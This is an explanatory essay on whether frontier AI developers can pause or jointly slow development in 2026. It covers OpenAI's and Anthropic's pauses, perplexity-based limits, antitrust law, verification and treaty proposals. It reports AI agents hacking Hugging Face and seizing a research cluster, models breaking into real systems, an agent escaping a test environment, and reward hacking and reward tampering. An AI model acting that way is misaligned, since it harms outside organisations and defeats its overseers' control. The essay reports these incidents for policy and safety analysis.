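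Shlegeris also worried about whether a developer would withdraw a misbehaving model. OpenAI quarantined the research model but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, even though some Sol agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had some justification, because customers' versions had safeguards that the test versions lacked. Still, it stopped this kind of training only after its agents had harmed another company, and restarted it within weeks.

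### A company stopping alone, or a short repair?

OpenAI announced the pause four days after Anthropic concluded that its own models did not need one. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she argues that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period.

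eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the pause "narrower than the word implies". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed it as a first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions". He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

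The pause is evidence against the simplest models of a race, in which no company would give up even two weeks. But OpenAI had selfish reasons to make these repairs. The agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters, and another attack on an outside company could have brought lawsuits just before the share sale. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

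Much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI itself, so a company that cared only about its profits might have paused too. The episode does not show what OpenAI would do if stopping meant losing its lead, or if the harm would fall almost entirely on other people.

### Did rivals slow down or pull ahead?

Anthropic appeared to be carrying on while OpenAI paused. In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that the report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". An analyst quoted in the article thought Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if its rivals slowed down and it did not.

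On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks on unreleased models "for several weeks". It had also suspended tests of those models' hacking ability. Most of the training had resumed by then, so the pause had probably begun before or soon after the company published its report.

Anthropic paused because its own models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and found three. A letter published by US Rep. Casar's office complains that the earliest case had gone unnoticed for about three months. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), adds that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the test concerned.

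OpenAI's openness led its closest rival to find similar failures and pause some work. This is the opposite of what the replacement argument predicts, although one case does not show how rivals would respond to a long pause. No rival is known to have overtaken OpenAI because of the pause, but it was so short that any gain by a rival would be hard to distinguish from the usual changes in which company has the best model.

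Each company announced its training pause only after much of the pause was over, so neither could rely on the other's restraint. In June, Anthropic had argued that one developer pausing alone would only change who was ahead, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's own pause in August was probably too small to test that claim.

### Anthropic's earlier repairs

Anthropic had interrupted some of its work before the July incidents. In February 2026 it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The model had begun writing notes in its code to an imaginary reviewer and adding needless caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits and changed the tasks that had encouraged them.

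By spring, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. Some runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide their thinking. In April the company froze changes to its main set of tasks for about a month while engineers rebuilt the system. They found faults in more than 10 per cent of the tasks and allowed those back only once they were fixed.

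Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, to see what such faults can do. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This suggests that the repairs addressed a cause of dangerous behaviour, but they did not prevent the August incident that AISI reported.

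Beginning in April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. This may have slowed pretraining, but Anthropic did not report delaying any particular pretraining run.

While Anthropic was training the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a software error taught the model to misbehave when it should only have learned to report its misbehaviour. Zvi recounts that Anthropic fixed the error and restarted training from an earlier point, even though the fix had removed most of the problem. Discarding flawed work is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a model, and Anthropic kept developing more capable systems while it made these repairs.

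### Keeping a model from the public

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld a language model, GPT-2, because of its possible dangers, the first time it had done so. GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce misinformation. It released a small version immediately, larger ones over the year, and the full model in November. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Dario Amodei led the team that built GPT-2, while Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued publicly for withholding it. Both later co-founded Anthropic.

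Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* says the fear about GPT-2 proved exaggerated. GPT-2 was far weaker than today's models, and OpenAI had few customers in 2019, so it had little to lose by withholding the model. The staged release did give OpenAI time to look for misuse of the smaller versions before publishing the larger ones.

Anthropic had much more to lose when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release on 7 April 2026. Euronews reported that Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, so Anthropic gave selected partners access for defensive work and offered $100 million in credits to organizations that wanted to check their systems. The delay gave defenders a chance to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

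In June Anthropic launched a successor as two configurations of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 has safeguards against hacking and went on general sale, while only approved partners could use Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards. Anthropic thus released the model to the public but continued to withhold its most dangerous uses. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra in September.

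Withholding a model works only until somebody else releases a comparable one. OpenAI expected that many other companies would soon have models, including open-source ones, that could hack as well as its own. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) cannot take them back or make every user keep the safeguards.

It also does little about dangers inside the company. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it often trained exploratory models it did not intend to release, so safety may not have been the reason for keeping Model 2 internal. Zvi notes that the company held a short review and limited where staff could use the model before allowing wider use.

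### Meta, Google, xAI and Chinese developers

In early August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. An outside testing company had mistakenly given the model internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Meta is not known to have paused any training in response.

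There is no publicly known case of Google, xAI or any Chinese developer pausing training because of a serious danger either. One of them could have done so without the public knowing, since Anthropic's pause was secret for several weeks.

These developers differ in how they can stop. Google can restrict a model that runs only on its own computers, but a Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights has to decide before release whether to restrict it. It is less clear who would argue for a pause at xAI. Zvi reports that Elon Musk said the company had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety.

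### Which dangers led to a stop?

| Case | Danger | What the company did | Degree of stopping | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | Misinformation | Released smaller versions first | Withholding | About nine months |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Reward hacking | Discarded and repeated some training | Brief pause | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Faulty training tasks | Froze changes to tasks | Partial pause | About a month |
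| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hacking by users | Gave access only to selected partners | Withholding | Safer successor on sale in June |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Attacks by agents, then Astra's hacking ability | Suspended some training and research | Partial pause | Two weeks, and up to 40 days for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unauthorised access by models | Suspended riskier training tasks and hacking tests | Partial pause | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
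| OpenAI, Astra, September 2026 | Hacking by users | Limited its most advanced hacking abilities | Partial withholding | Began with selected testers |
| Meta, August 2026 | Unauthorised access by a model | Disclosed the incident | None known | |
| Google, xAI and Chinese developers | | No pause or halt announced | None known | |

None of these companies halted a line of research. OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", but it published no evidence that its overall progress had slowed. The two-week pause affected one stage of training, and researchers may have made up some of the lost time by working on other things.

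The largest stops of 2026 were responses to hacking and weak security. Managers can get definite evidence of these dangers, because a model either breaks into a protected computer or fails, and engineers can test whether a repair keeps it out. The harm can also come within days and damage the company itself. Anthropic's work on reward hacking was closer to the paperclip problem, because it was meant to change what models learned to pursue, but it interrupted much less of the company's work.

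Anthropic's remaining promise to delay development depends largely on when AI could take over its research, and a company would find that moment harder to recognise. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to diagnose technical problems that arose inside the company. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 per cent of them and Mythos 5 diagnosed 50.3 per cent. Zvi reports that Anthropic would expect about 85 per cent from a model able to replace its researchers. Anthropic was less sure of its overall judgement than before, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

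## Could companies stop together, and who could make them?

During 2026 the leading companies moved from asking for a way to slow down to proposing specific limits, but they have not agreed on any. A joint stop would address the objection that if one company stops, a less careful rival will carry on. It would need rules that the companies could check and someone could enforce.

### From an option to a limit

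Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and trains its own successor, because small faults in one model might compound as each model built the next. Claude already wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems.

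Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The methods needed to verify this did not exist, and Anthropic promised to research them and help build them.

In September Dario Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that two things had changed his mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

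1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

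Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed the call, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. But supporting a slowdown in general doesn't constrain a company until somebody sets a specific limit. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

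In November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that developers should agree on the limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did say that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

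In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair to the text as it stands, since a limit without a number cannot stop anyone. However, OpenAI had also suggested a way to produce the number.

### Can perplexity measure how capable a model is?

Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the N words that actually came next, then

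perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Perplexity reflects gains from using computing power more efficiently, which the more familiar idea of a cap on computing power would miss. A commenter from METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

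Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples, all older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

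Kaplan's second objection was that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. The company would be gaming the measure, much as a model does in reward hacking. He also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

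Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would escape such a limit. Downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best downloadable models did overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). A cap would therefore roughly halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies' models, particularly if the cap led them to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

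Kaplan would also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but they are harder to measure, and a company could train a model to do badly on a capability test just as it could make its loss look worse. Several imperfect measures would still be harder to cheat than one, because a trick that distorts one score may not change the others.

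By early December, the companies had exchanged data and proposals but no binding promises. Publishing the data was a real concession, since Pachocki acknowledged that it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Companies have also begun to arrange outside evaluation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has announced a pilot "towards embedded evaluations" at OpenAI.

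### Could an agreement to pause be illegal?

American competition law may forbid the companies to go further. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause has this form, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

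Safety may not be a good defence against an antitrust claim. An American engineers' society once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. A court might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a company that wrongly expected that could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damage it caused.

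The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has investigated the danger and reduced it. They describe four versions, and Felstead's analysis suggests how each would fare:

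| Version | What leads to a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each developer | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Joint agreement | Conditions that the developers have accepted together | High |
| Shared auditor | A failed test, run by one auditor for all of them | Lower, but one company's failure still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | A law | Mostly removed, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

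Features such as a firm commitment, inspections and penalties for leaving would make a pause hold, but they are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

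Guidance might be enough for testing and sharing information about incidents. It would give less protection to a binding pause, because private customers and state governments can sue even when federal officials choose not to. The law still leaves each company free to slow down separately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, two firms can sustain a slower pace just by watching each other, and publishing figures on their progress makes this easier. Antitrust law therefore gives a company good reason not to sign a joint pause, but it does not explain why a company does nothing by itself.

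### Who would know if a company cheated?

Anthropic wrote in June that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Training uses the same chips as ordinary business, and a company that secretly carried on while others paused could take the lead. A large data centre is easy to see and needs a lot of electricity, but an outside observer cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

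The more likely inspectors are to catch cheating, the smaller the penalty needed to deter it. Suppose a company that cares only about money would gain $200 billion by cheating during a pause if nobody noticed, and nothing if somebody did. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, the penalty must be above $200 billion to deter the company. If the chance is 90 per cent, about $22 billion is enough. The highest fine for one violation of California's AI safety law is $1 million, which would deter the company only if the chance of discovery were above 99.999 per cent.

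Evaluators inside each company would make discovery much more likely. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could see how a company divides its computing power between research and customers, one of the three things Anthropic now reports. However, they can inspect only what they know about, and a company that invites them in can presumably ask them to leave unless the law forbids it.

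Developers outside the agreement limit how much time a slowdown can gain. Suppose the companies inside are six months ahead and slow to half their normal speed. After a year they have made six months' worth of progress, while the outsiders have made twelve months' worth and caught up. By then the slowdown has delayed the companies' progress by six months, the length of their original lead. Spreading the slowdown out differently would not gain them more time before the outsiders caught up. Amodei's extra year or two would need a lead of that length, or outsiders who slow down too. Some outsiders might slow without agreeing to, because developers who learn by copying the leaders would have less to copy.

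Downloadable models make the problem worse because nobody can recall the copies. If every company stopped pretraining tomorrow, people could still improve the published models with reinforcement learning and better software. Ivanov found both kinds of progress at a fixed perplexity. An agreement could limit future releases but would have little effect on the models already in circulation.

### What governments can already do

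In June 2026 the US government showed that it could remove a frontier model from the market within days. A presidential order that month set up a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine the strongest models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing system. But on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

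Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A company may be more willing to volunteer for a review if it knows officials can block its product anyway. But outsiders cannot judge whether the government uses this power to prevent catastrophes or for some other purpose. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the arrangement, according to The Information.

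The episode is good evidence that a stop is possible despite competition, since Anthropic was forced to give up almost three weeks of sales from its best models. The episode is much weaker evidence that a government could stop research, because a developer whose model is taken off the market can still train the next one.

American lawmakers have also proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, while the British government has rejected a similar idea. An emergency power to shut down an AI system depends on someone recognising the emergency. In July, OpenAI's agents had been running their own code on Hugging Face's computers for eight days before a security alert led staff to them. A government relying on the company's reports would have learned of it even later. The power would also come too late if a system had already copied itself to computers in other countries. It would be more useful for stopping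 a training run that looked dangerous while the model was still in one data centre.

A law that made every developer stop when its model reached a stated level of danger would have a clear advantage over a voluntary agreement. Each company would know that its domestic rivals had to stop too, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. But the law would not bind foreign developers.

### What a worldwide halt would require

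*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, proposes that governments build an "off switch" before deciding whether to stop. The switch would consist of the technical systems, laws and institutions needed to restrict dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments that disagree about the danger could still build it together, because building it would not commit them to using it. Anthropic's call for an "option" to pause follows the same logic.

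Scher and other MIRI researchers later drafted a treaty for the halt itself, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. People could keep using existing AI systems. Members would track advanced chips and let inspectors monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s. Working at 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so anyone cheating would have to assemble many more without being noticed.

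A fixed limit on calculations weakens as methods improve. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, after five years 10²⁴ calculations would do work that once took 32 times as many. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient or help violators avoid detection. This research is harder to police than chips, because a few people can do some of it with modest equipment. Its drafters thought the treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they accepted that new methods could undermine it and that governments still lacked the political will to sign it.

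Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify a stop. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. Anthropic adds that such arrangements took decades to build. Inspectors could count missiles, and each government already controlled its own, whereas an AI treaty would have to cover private companies and chips that have thousands of legitimate uses.

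### The case against stopping together

The most direct harm from a halt would be losing the good that AI would have done in the meantime. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wrote that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in twenty, each year of delay would mean about three million more deaths. This is a strong argument against a long halt to avoid a small risk, but a much weaker one against a slower pace or a pause limited to the most dangerous research, since doctors and scientists could still use existing models.

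A pause may also suit the companies that propose it. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls it "pretty convenient" for Anthropic if competitors stop developing while it continues to earn billions from the models it already sells. The suspicion is reasonable if every company pauses at once, because the leader keeps its lead. A common ceiling would instead stop the leader first and let the others catch up. Companies with an interest in freezing the market should therefore prefer a pause, but OpenAI proposed a ceiling. Felstead wants narrow conditions on any exception to antitrust law, so that companies can't use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

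Some critics reject the reason for stopping. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, disputes that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful autonomous AI. If the group is right, a halt would give up the benefits of faster research to prevent something that would not have happened anyway. Its argument has less force against a pause prompted by the agents' attacks of 2026, which did not require self-improvement.

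Enforcing a halt would also give governments a great deal of control over research. Officials would need to know who owns advanced chips and what those chips are running, and under the MIRI treaty they could forbid scientists to study certain methods. A government could use the same powers against political opponents or to favour a national champion. It might also stop private companies while its own military laboratories carried on. A national security exemption would let the work continue in the places foreign inspectors would find hardest to enter.
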